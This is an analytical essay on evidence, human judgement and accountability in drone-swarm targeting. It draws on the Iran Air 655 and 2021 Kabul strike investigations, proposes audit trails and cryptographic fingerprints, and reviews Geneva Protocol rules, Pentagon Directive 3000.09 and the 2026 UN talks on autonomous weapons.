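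A civilian design shows how an interface can mix approval and verification. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose an untested phone app for directing several drones, with a lost hiker as the worked example. If the user says "follow the red sedan", the drone sends a paused picture with a box round the car, and the user accepts it, picks another or rejects them all. The user can verify that the box contains a red sedan, but the picture may not help them tell whether it is the right one.

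In the same design, some simple commands for a single drone run after one second unless the user cancels them. That is sensible for a short sideways move. If the same rule applied to targets, an operator who had looked away would be indistinguishable from one who agreed. For commands that refer to a tracked person, Krishnan and Ting avoid this by always requiring explicit confirmation.

For an investigator, the most useful record of an approval would include what was on the screen, when it arrived and how long the operator had it open. "Approved at 14:06, label only" and "approved at 14:06, picture open for 12 seconds" are almost the same length but describe very different decisions. An operator who had the picture open for 12 seconds may still not have thought about it, but one who approved before it arrived can't have used it to check the label.

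### The case for showing people less

Operators can still be given too much data. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army officer who now runs a company, says that radio reports from several people at once were already confusing, and that the flood of data from new systems has made things worse. In Shephard Media's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data*, he recommends simplifying what reaches the operator. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his view seems to be supported by the experience of the OFFSET commander who spent more than three minutes in overload trying to establish the state of the swarm.

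People also make many mistakes on their own. The students in the laboratory were wrong 28 percent of the time before the robot gave any advice, and the American observers of the 2021 Kabul strike misjudged a car they could watch on video. A fair comparison measures a detector's errors against those of real observers, who get tired.

In the example, a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 1,000 objects would need almost 2 hours and 50 minutes. If that person missed two targets, they would have done worse than the detector, which missed one. The detector cuts the work to eight minutes, so the operator has time to look at each report properly. Operators may well make better decisions from selected evidence than from full video.

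But this is only an argument for sending 48 pictures instead of 1,000, not for sending none. At 5 kilobytes each, the 48 pictures total 240 kilobytes, about as much as one second of video at 2 megabits per second. The labels alone would take about 10 kilobytes. On a very bad link, that difference can determine whether anything arrives in time. In that case, an evidence chain at least lets the operator request the most important picture.

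### Five displays for the same objects

The three main studies can't be used to estimate how many more errors an operator would catch with a picture than with a label, because none of them showed people the same objects with different amounts of evidence. Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot's body and behaviour, Horowitz and Kahn varied the adviser and its description, and the OFFSET team varied the missions and the swarm.

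A direct test would show trained operators the same set of reports, for which the testers know the correct answers, on five displays: the label, the label with a confidence score, an image crop, a crop with an explanation, and full video. The deadline should include the time needed to send each display's data over the link, because otherwise the test would unfairly favour video.

The false reports should also be of several kinds, because each display can expose only some of them:

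| Planted error | Could a crop expose it? | Could video expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tractor labelled as a tank | Usually | Usually |
| A real tank with a bus just outside the crop | No | Yes, if the camera covers the area |
| A captured tank that now belongs to friendly forces | Only if markings are visible | Perhaps, from its behaviour |

The confidence score and the explanation both come from the software that made the judgement, so they might make operators more likely to approve reports without making them better at telling true reports from false ones. If testers recorded only how often operators agreed with the machine, they would mistake the extra approvals for an improvement. For each display, testers need to measure both the share of false reports that operators reject and the share of true reports that they accept.

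A test with roughly 80 false reports per display would be large enough to detect an increase from 60 to 80 percent in the share that operators catch, by the usual statistical standards and if the judgements are independent. Three operators who each worked through the 48 reports in the example would see about 87 false ones in total. More operators would be better, since three people may share habits. An army could run the experiment on recorded video, without flying any drones.

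## Iran Air 655 and the Kabul strike: what the recordings showed

In war, unlike in an experiment, a mistaken judgement may come to light only when someone compares it with a recording. In 1988, the crew of an American warship relied on symbols and spoken reports when they shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner. In 2021, an American team followed a car in Kabul on live video for eight hours, then killed ten civilians in a strike. Recordings later contradicted what both groups had believed.

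### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. About 290 people died. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) follows the flight almost second by second, because the ship's computers had recorded it on magnetic tape.

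The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airfield that fighters also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the command room. The captain watched large screens that showed each aircraft as a symbol with its course, speed and a short typed label. About three minutes after take-off, a crew member labeled the airliner "F-14", an American-built fighter that Iran flew.

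The label came from a momentary IFF reply in Mode 2, which military aircraft use. The tapes contain no such reply from the airliner, only the Mode 3 code that its control tower had assigned. They also contain the operators' button presses, which suggest how the error happened. The identification operator's console picked up replies from only one distance at a time, and the operator had to adjust that distance by hand to follow an aircraft. The console stayed set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the Mode 2 reply.

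Shortly before he fired, the captain heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship, but it was climbing. The large screens could not display altitude, but the officer who advised the captain on air threats had a small display in front of him that could. He didn't check it, because he trusted the crew member who reported the descent. The ship's radio warnings had also given the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000 and 10,000.

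| | The ship's report that day | The ship's tapes at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode 2, code 1100 | Mode 3, code 6760 |

One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet from just before the launch. The tapes show the aircraft at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea, so he probably remembered a real figure but got its timing wrong.

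It remains uncertain why anyone reported a descent, because the investigators had to rely on testimony for what people said to one another inside the ship. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the data to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought that the crew member might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the altitude.

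The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since the aircraft was heading for the ship without answering warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. The captain called it one piece of information among many. The tapes can't show what he would have done with the right altitude, but the investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's computers.

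### What the tapes added to the testimony

Without the tapes, the investigators would have had contradictory accounts from two crews. On the Vincennes, three people supported the crew member who reported that the aircraft was descending. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, people saw it climbing, and some judged it to be a passenger flight. They recalled telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

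The first official account was based on the Vincennes crew's reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's early public statement that the aircraft was diving outside its usual air corridor with the finding that it was climbing inside it.

A courier collected the tapes two days after the shooting, and a naval laboratory sent its first results three days later. Less than 1 percent of one non-critical tape was unreadable, but the laboratory could extract no data from the software that ran the large displays. According to the Department of Defense investigators, this made it impossible to determine what the captain and his two main advisers, who made the decision to fire, had done at their own consoles.

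### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 U.S. service members and more than 100 civilians. In a briefing, the commander of U.S. Central Command (2021) described more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in this intelligence, but many cars in Kabul fit that description.

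That morning, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to the local branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, and the team followed it for the rest of the day. Men unloaded bags and jugs at one stop, and later loaded the boot with items that the observers took to be explosives. The building at that stop contained the office of Nutrition and Education International, the aid organisation that employed the driver.

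At 4:51 p.m., the car backed into a compound about 3 kilometres from the airport. The strike team believed that only two men were there and that no civilians were nearby. A missile hit the car at 4:53, killing three men and seven children.

The team then made an error in assessing the damage that seemed to confirm their earlier error in identifying the target. The fireball was larger than the missile alone should have caused, so they reported a secondary explosion, which suggested that the car had been carrying a bomb. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

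The two teams had very different information:

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What reached the decision-makers | Symbols, labels and spoken reports | Live video and intelligence reports |
| What they could inspect | Altitude, but only on the small displays | The car for eight hours, the final compound for about two minutes |
| Time to hold fire | About 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain learned of the aircraft | Until launch, with no fixed deadline |
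| Record | Radar tracks, IFF replies and many button presses | Video and the team's communications |

### Why the video did not prevent the strike

The Kabul team had the fullest of the four levels of reporting, and the video contained evidence against the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that it showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. CBS News quoted him as saying that the team "100% did not pick up on the child" at the time.

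The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of Said's findings, attributes the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. A man carrying a jug looks the same whether it contains water or explosives. Once the observers believed they were following a bomber, each ambiguous stop seemed to confirm it. Extra cameras would not have corrected this, because the people interpreting the pictures shared one theory about the car.

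Central Command's commander said both that the strike was not rushed and that his forces lacked the luxury of time. Both statements fit the timeline, because the team had eight hours to decide whether the car was a threat but only about two minutes to find out who was in the last compound. A single 5-kilobyte picture would have taken a third of those two minutes to send over a swarm's 1-kilobit-per-second link.

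Said advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he considered very unusual. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replies that his own account raises serious questions about the programme's methods. Said is right that one strike can't show how often observers make such mistakes, since that would also require counting the strikes they judged correctly. But one case is enough to show that people who have video can still miss what matters in it.

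This is not a reason to send less data. If the drones had sent only "white Corolla, 90 percent", nobody could have seen the child before the strike or found the child afterwards. Said's recommendations included procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians. One way to combine the two would be to add a final check by someone who has not heard the theory about the target and who reports only who is there, which would require a picture.

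### How the recordings exposed the mistakes

The Vincennes tapes held tracks that the ship's computers had already calculated, not raw radar echoes. Investigators could still identify the error because the computers had tracked the airliner correctly and the crew had misreported it. A record can expose only errors made after the earliest stage it preserves. If a swarm logged only labels, investigators could tell that an operator had misread "tractor" as "tank", but they would need the image to tell that the software had mislabeled a tractor as a tank.

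In Kabul the military had the image, so the delay in admitting its mistake had another cause. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that analysts believed within three hours that three children had died. A military spokesman said that day that there were no indications of civilian deaths. Central Command says it publicly acknowledged the possibility after about six hours. Yet three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still called it righteous, and the military did not admit its mistake until 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

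Overhead video also couldn't show who the driver was or why he was carrying jugs. Central Command's investigators used outside material, including some from The New York Times. Said's team interviewed 29 people. It also reviewed the strike team's communications and intelligence, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Said found no violation of the law of war.

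A recording is also useful only if someone has a reason to review it. The strike team reviewed its footage because people in Kabul had reported civilian deaths. If a swarm attacks where no reporter or neighbour can reach, recordings of its mistakes may go unexamined. A military could reduce this risk by reviewing a random sample of strikes, including those that appear to have gone well, even when the law doesn't require an investigation.

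### What a swarm would have to record

An audit trail for a swarm has to cover several machines as well as the people who command them:

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor frames, including some from before the detection | What the object was and who was near it |
| Model and library version | Whether the same software produces the same label again |
| Mission limits, such as area, time, target classes and thresholds | Whether the software broke its limits, or the limits allowed the mistake |
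| Messages between drones | Which drone made the judgement and which drones repeated it |
| What the operator saw | Whether the evidence was on the screen when the operator decided |
| Timings of every message, decision and command | Whether a stop command could have arrived in time |

The messages between drones matter because one drone can adopt another's conclusion. The reviewers of the Vincennes shooting could not tell whether the three people who supported the report that the plane was descending had reached that view independently. If four drones report a tank, their messages should show whether each examined its own image or copied the first drone's label.

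A recording of the operator's screen doesn't have to cross the contested link, so it is among the easiest items to save. It would provide the kind of record that is missing for the captain's console. The ground station should save the screen as the operator saw it, because replaying the data later on newer display software may show something different.

Each message also needs a sending time and an arrival time. Suppose an operator sends "stop" at 14:06:10, the drone releases its bomb at 14:06:40 and the command arrives at 14:06:52. A record with only the sending time would suggest that the drone disobeyed, and one with only the arrival time that the operator was too slow. The drones' clocks must agree, but on a short flight, setting all the clocks together before take-off is enough, because a quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains only about 0.07 seconds in an hour.

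Log entries ordered only by time don't show what caused what. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives an example of a drone log in which each entry can include a reference to the earlier entry that led to it. In the example, the pilot wants to go left, the controller sends the command, the receiver passes it on, and the flight computer lowers the voltage of the left engine. In a swarm, an investigator could follow such references back from a bomb's release to a camera frame or another drone's message.

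An hour of video and messages from ten drones would fit on one ordinary memory card, so the difficulty is getting the record back.

### Recorders in service and recorders on paper

The Vincennes's data tapes and the Kabul video came from equipment in operational use, while several designs for smaller or more autonomous drones come from research. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019) describes a swarm logger meant to help developers analyse how the aircraft behaved. The logger stores system states, events, flight data and selected images. An investigator would want to know who or what selected the images, since a detector can't pick out images of objects it missed.

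*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a much fuller record for armed drones. A tamper-proof box on board would store all the sensor data with its time and origin, along with the action the drone took in response. The box would work as an append-only ledger, so software could add entries but not change old ones.

The same box would hold the mission's tasks and act as the drone's command centre. This makes it easy to record every action, but a recorder is more convincing when it is separate from the component whose decisions it records. If the drone is a loitering munition, its explosion will probably destroy the ledger along with the target, even if the box is tamper-proof.

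| Record | Status |
|---|---|
| Radar tracks and button presses on the Vincennes | In service in 1988 |
| Drone video and team communications in Kabul | In service in 2021 |
| Logger in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* | Research design |
| Tamper-proof box in *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* | Proposal |
| Fingerprint sent at the time of the decision | Suggestion, explained below |

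Militaries may use better recorders than they describe in public, so the table is not a complete account of what exists.

### A fingerprint in a quarter of a second

A drone whose link is too slow to send its video before it attacks can still send a cryptographic fingerprint of the video, which is a short number calculated from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint from any amount of data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

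A swarm could use it as follows:

1. The drone stores the frames behind its judgement, together with the label, the mission limits and the software version.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of this material.
3. It sends the fingerprint with its report before it attacks, and the ground station saves both with the time of arrival.
4. If someone later recovers the drone's memory, an investigator calculates the fingerprint again and compares the two.

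The 32-byte fingerprint lengthens a 200-byte report by 16 percent and takes 0.256 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second, not counting error correction. A match proves that the recovered data have not changed since the drone sent the fingerprint.

If the whole recording has a single fingerprint, the check fails when even one frame is damaged. The drone can avoid this by calculating a fingerprint for each frame, then combining the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 frames, or about 34 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, this takes ten rounds. The drone still sends only the last fingerprint. Beside each frame, it stores the ten other fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation, which take up 320 bytes. An investigator who recovers one intact frame and those 320 bytes can verify that frame without the others.

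A match does not show that the judgement was right. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, the fingerprint will still match the pictures it mislabelled. A match also does not prove that the pictures came from the camera, because an attacker could alter the software to calculate a fingerprint for false frames or to leave out inconvenient ones.

*Privadome* (2022) is a research system for auditing how delivery drones protect people's privacy in their footage. It stores and signs its audit trail in a protected part of the drone's processor, which other software on the drone should not be able to alter. Without such hardware, people have to trust that the drone's ordinary software is intact. An armed drone should likewise calculate its fingerprints in protected hardware, as close to the camera as possible.

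The fingerprint would have changed little in either disaster, because neither investigation's findings depended on whether the recordings had been altered. It mainly helps people who don't trust the military that holds the data. In 1988, outsiders had to rely on the Navy's account of what happened to the tapes in the two days before the courier took them. A fingerprint sent to another organisation during the engagement would have let them check whether the tapes were altered in that time.

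If the explosion destroys the memory, the 32-byte fingerprint is useless, because nobody can rebuild a picture from it. When there is time to send an image, even one of 5 kilobytes is far more useful, because someone can look at it.

### Copies on other drones

Before striking, an attack drone could send its evidence to another drone. Drones flying close together may still exchange data when jamming has cut their link to the ground. If the link between them carries 100 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 4 seconds to send.

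How well this works depends on what the other drones do next. If three of them store the picture and each has a 40 percent chance of being lost, all three copies will be lost about 6 percent of the time, assuming the losses are independent. One air-defence battery could shoot down all three, so the real figure would be higher. If all three are loitering munitions that will also attack, no copy survives. A swarm that must preserve a record therefore needs at least one aircraft assigned to return, such as the scout that accompanies Swarmer's bombers.

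The scout can also film the target from its own position before and after the strike. That footage would be better evidence than a copy of the attacking drone's data, because it doesn't depend on what that drone saved. During the Vincennes shooting, a British warship, HMS Beaver, happened to be listening to the civilian distress frequency and recorded the warnings. The investigators later received its recordings, so they had a source for the warnings other than the Vincennes itself.

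### Waiting for a better link

A drone that survives can store its evidence and send it later. A minute of 2-megabit video takes 2 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second and 3 hours 20 minutes at 10 kilobits per second. On the slower link, landing the drone and removing its memory card is usually quicker. Until the footage is retrieved, the drone must not record over the minutes around a decision.

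The military also has to decide to send the images. In the Swedish delayed-upload test, the listed backlog included no raw images. A swarm that followed the same policy would leave investigators with only its conclusions, even after completing its upload.

### Secret and captured records

Records of the Kabul strike survive, but the public cannot see all of them. Said's full report and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) are both classified. The first footage became public nearly five months after the strike, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022). A year later, a lawsuit led to the release of 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

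Some of this secrecy is justified, because video reveals how well a drone's sensors work and an investigation may name intelligence sources. A military could still publish the fingerprint on the day of a strike without revealing anything in the footage. Years later, a judge or inspector with access to secret material could use the fingerprint to confirm that the footage on file was the original. If the military released only some frames, outsiders could check each frame with its ten stored fingerprints. But blurring a face or compressing the video for television changes the data, so an honestly edited copy would fail the check.

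A drone that crashes without exploding creates the opposite problem, because the enemy may capture it and recover its images, launch position and threat library. The military could program drones to erase their memory when they lose contact, but this would also erase the evidence of any mistake the drones had just made.

Encryption is a better answer. The drone can carry a key that only encrypts the stored data, while the decryption key stays at base. An enemy who recovers the memory card can't read it. But if that card holds the only copy, the drone's owner can't read the data either. An outside investigator would need the card from one side and the key from the other, and enemies rarely cooperate to that extent. In 1988, the American investigators asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder but finished their report without it.

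## Rules on human judgement and responsibility

The main rules for an attack based on a drone's report come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. No treaty on the laws of war mentions drones that send conclusions and keep the sensor data on board. The Protocol's rules bind people and governments, so they apply to the people who launch the drone, read its reports and decide to fire.

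### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects places such as houses and schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

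Article 57 doesn't mention pictures, so a commander could verify the label "armoured vehicle" with a second scout, an intercepted radio message or a soldier with binoculars. Whether the label alone is enough depends heavily on the place. In the earlier example of a swarm that examined 1,000 objects, only 39 percent of the detector's reports were right. Anyone who fired on every reported object would mostly hit things that were not targets, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of protection. On a desert road that only an enemy column uses, the same label might be enough.

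Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that people cannot fully discharge their duty to verify targets at the moment they activate an autonomous weapon. He breaks verification into elements and identifies which fall to people and which to the machine. In the Swedish test, for example, people decided which kinds of vehicle mattered most, and the software decided whether an object was one of them. If nobody can check the software's decisions during the flight, people's part in verification is to test the software and choose where to send it.

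### Two readings of "feasible"

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them. In a well-known precedent for this principle, an American tribunal at Nuremberg in 1948 acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him.

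On this reading, a court would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the label they received. This standard is fair to individuals, and no army could fight under a rule based on hindsight. Taken alone, however, it gives militaries a bad incentive. Commanders have less to answer for when their drones transmit less, so a military could reduce its legal exposure by buying drones that send only conclusions.

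Under the other reading, the law also covers the choice of such a drone. Article 57 supports this, because it separately requires feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering information about targets, and that commanders need some discretion over which resources to use.

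This reading has limits too. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, so it doesn't cover an official who only bought the drones five years earlier. It also doesn't oblige a poor army to buy the best equipment. If the only alternative is unguided artillery, a drone that sends reports with little detail may still be the more careful choice.

| Situation | Judging only the decision to fire | Judging the choice of system as well |
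|---|---|---|
| Unexpected jamming blocks a picture that the drone would normally send | Not at fault for lacking the picture | Same |
| A 5-kilobyte picture would take 4 seconds, but nobody requests it | Probably at fault, since the picture was available | Same |
| A planner sends a label-only drone over a town when one that sends pictures is free | Probably not at fault | Planner probably at fault |
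| A unit owns only label-only drones | Probably not at fault | Depends on whether it could wait, use another source or avoid populated areas |

The two readings of Article 57 conflict less than they seem to, because a court can judge each decision by what the person making it knew at the time. A planner who picks a label-only drone for a town already knows that nobody will see the target. The better reading seems to be that Article 57 covers the choice of drone, although courts have yet to settle how it applies to drones that send labels without images.

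A slow link is not an automatic excuse under either reading. A 5-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second, and waiting that long is practicable if the target is a parked vehicle that threatens nobody in the meantime.

### When an error becomes apparent

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. In Kabul, the video showed a child two minutes before the launch. If an observer had noticed the child, the team would have had to reconsider at once. If the drone had sent only its conclusion, the team would have had no video in which to notice the child.

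The same problem arises if the software does detect the child. It might log "person, 60 percent" beside the car and leave the entry out of its report because the mission required reports only on vehicles. The entry would not oblige anyone to cancel the attack, because no human would have read it. Commanders can partly fix this by having the drone programmed before take-off to break off when it detects people near the target, but this protects only people the software recognises.

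The law doesn't require every weapon to be recallable until impact. Armies have used "fire and forget" missiles for decades, and nobody seriously claims they are illegal for that reason. But the harder a weapon is to stop, the more the attacker depends on having verified the target beforehand.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes daily

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's own rules also require such reviews. A review is a good time to ask what operators will see, because nobody is under fire and the reviewers can demand test results. They could ask how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry and how many of these mistakes operators catch with the planned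 display.

An unarmed scout might escape review, because it is debatable whether a sensor that supplies targets is itself a means of warfare. Frequent updates also complicate review. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) proposed in its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) that states should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. That proposal would seem to cover a new threat library that changes what a drone labels as a tank.

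Lawyers can't review several versions a day, the pace Scaleout's chief executive would like. They could instead approve a set of test images and maximum error rates once. Engineers would then test each version on those images, and the lawyers would review only versions that failed or added a new kind of target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that their design allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive uses the word "judgment" rather than "control", and applies it to the use of force in general. A commander who decides to release a swarm over a certain area for an hour is exercising judgement over the use of force, even if software then picks every target.

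The sentence's wording doesn't require anyone to view sensor data or approve each target. This is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The crew of a warship under missile attack has no time to approve each shot, and Sari notes that automatic guns such as the American Phalanx have defended ships since the early 1980s. This flexibility is a problem because the phrase can also cover a drone that reports "armoured vehicle" over farmland.

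The directive is more specific about the operator's interface, which must be readily understandable, give feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status includes whether a drone is armed or has lost its link, so a screen could meet these requirements without showing the target. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A drone that sends only labels could therefore comply with the directive, but someone who fires on a label without further checks would still violate the duty to verify.

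With some exceptions, the directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, generally does not need this approval. This gives developers a reason to add a button for approving targets, but not to provide the evidence an operator needs to judge each target. The directive does not apply to DARPA's module because the module excludes lethal decisions.

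No revised text was publicly known by early December 2026, despite the review that the White House had ordered.

### American and NATO promises of traceable AI

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is traceability, which means that relevant personnel should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources, design and documentation should be open to audit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a similar principle, "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be understandable and there should be procedures for reviewing them. The strategy also requires clear human responsibility.

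These commitments mainly concern how people build and test a system. A developer who documented every training image and software version could reasonably claim traceability, even if the drone deleted the only picture of the vehicle it attacked.

### The UN text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the UN expert group agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text four days later at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The text characterises the weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict. It also includes measures to reduce risk and keep people responsible.

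The characterisation covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator. In a statement recorded in another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon's capability is what counts, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular group of targets that people have chosen, such as one formation, from a general class within which the software finds its own targets. His explanation suggests the following results for systems like those in Sweden and Ukraine:

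| System | Who determines the target | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish test drone | Software, using priorities that people set | Yes |
| Drone that follows an object a pilot picked on video | The pilot | Probably not |
| Swarm sent against one particular tank formation | People choose the formation | Probably not |
| Unarmed scout that reports to an artillery battery | The person who orders fire | No |

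The last row matters most for reports that contain only conclusions. If a person fires on something a drone wrongly reported as an "armoured vehicle", the text on autonomous weapons doesn't apply, because a human made the decision, even if that human knew only what the drone reported.

The December draft gives a fuller idea of what diplomats mean by human judgement and control. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. Most of them can work without a radio link or a picture:

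| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Effect on a drone that keeps its images |
|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Works during jamming |
| Prevent the software from significantly changing the mission without a person | Works during jamming, if the software is reliable |
| Allow timely deactivation "and/or" include self-destruction or similar mechanisms | The drone may not need to receive a stop command |
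| Provide understandable interfaces | A clear label might qualify |
| Reduce automation bias as far as possible | Training might qualify |
| Investigate incidents effectively | Needs evidence, but the draft doesn't require the drone to save any |

Later drafts briefly went further. The December draft didn't mention traceability, but by July 2026 the text required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed this language as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript.

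A day later, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms in that part of the text as agreed legal language. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he tried to keep the terms by adding explanations. This failed, and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text contains none of the four requirements. It also lost its references to design, development and ethical considerations, and its scope narrowed from all international law to the law of war.

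Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not say which government was behind each deletion. The United States said publicly on 3 September that the main remaining work was technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear which parts were not legal principles. This objection has some merit, at least for explainability, which a company might claim to provide by attaching a reason code to each report. But traceability could have been defined simply, for example as saving the images behind each attack, and the Pentagon had already adopted the term for its own AI.

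The chair himself also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

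Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the terms "control" and "human judgement" set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control during every phase of an attack. It added that the report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Investigators may need both to find out why a drone mislabelled a target.

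### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The text went to a November conference of the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. By September, 70 of those states, a majority, supported negotiations on binding rules, according to figures from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that Human Rights Watch cites. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

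The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The experts can recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate does not commit states to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

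Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, quotes Stop Killer Robots describing a "watered-down mandate". Advocacy groups blamed Russia in particular. A draft instrument could still restore traceability, but the states that opposed it in September will have the same veto.

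### What each side wants

The ICRC wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. In its August paper it proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example of an object whose status can change is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone's image classifier works best on objects that are military by nature, because a tank can be recognised by its shape, while the status of a bus depends on how people are using it. The restriction wouldn't prevent misidentification, such as an attack on a tractor labelled as a tank.

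The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and that users need a working understanding of the system to have that control. The coalition wants a treaty with both prohibitions and positive obligations.

Russia argues that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and sees no convincing case for preventive bans. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

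The argument that onboard software could reduce harm is a serious one, because human observers also make terrible mistakes. If the software could recognise a red cross that a tired operator misses, banning it would lead to deaths. But a military needs the images to compare the software's reports with what was there and show that it does better than people. Opponents of new rules would therefore have a stronger case if they supported traceability.

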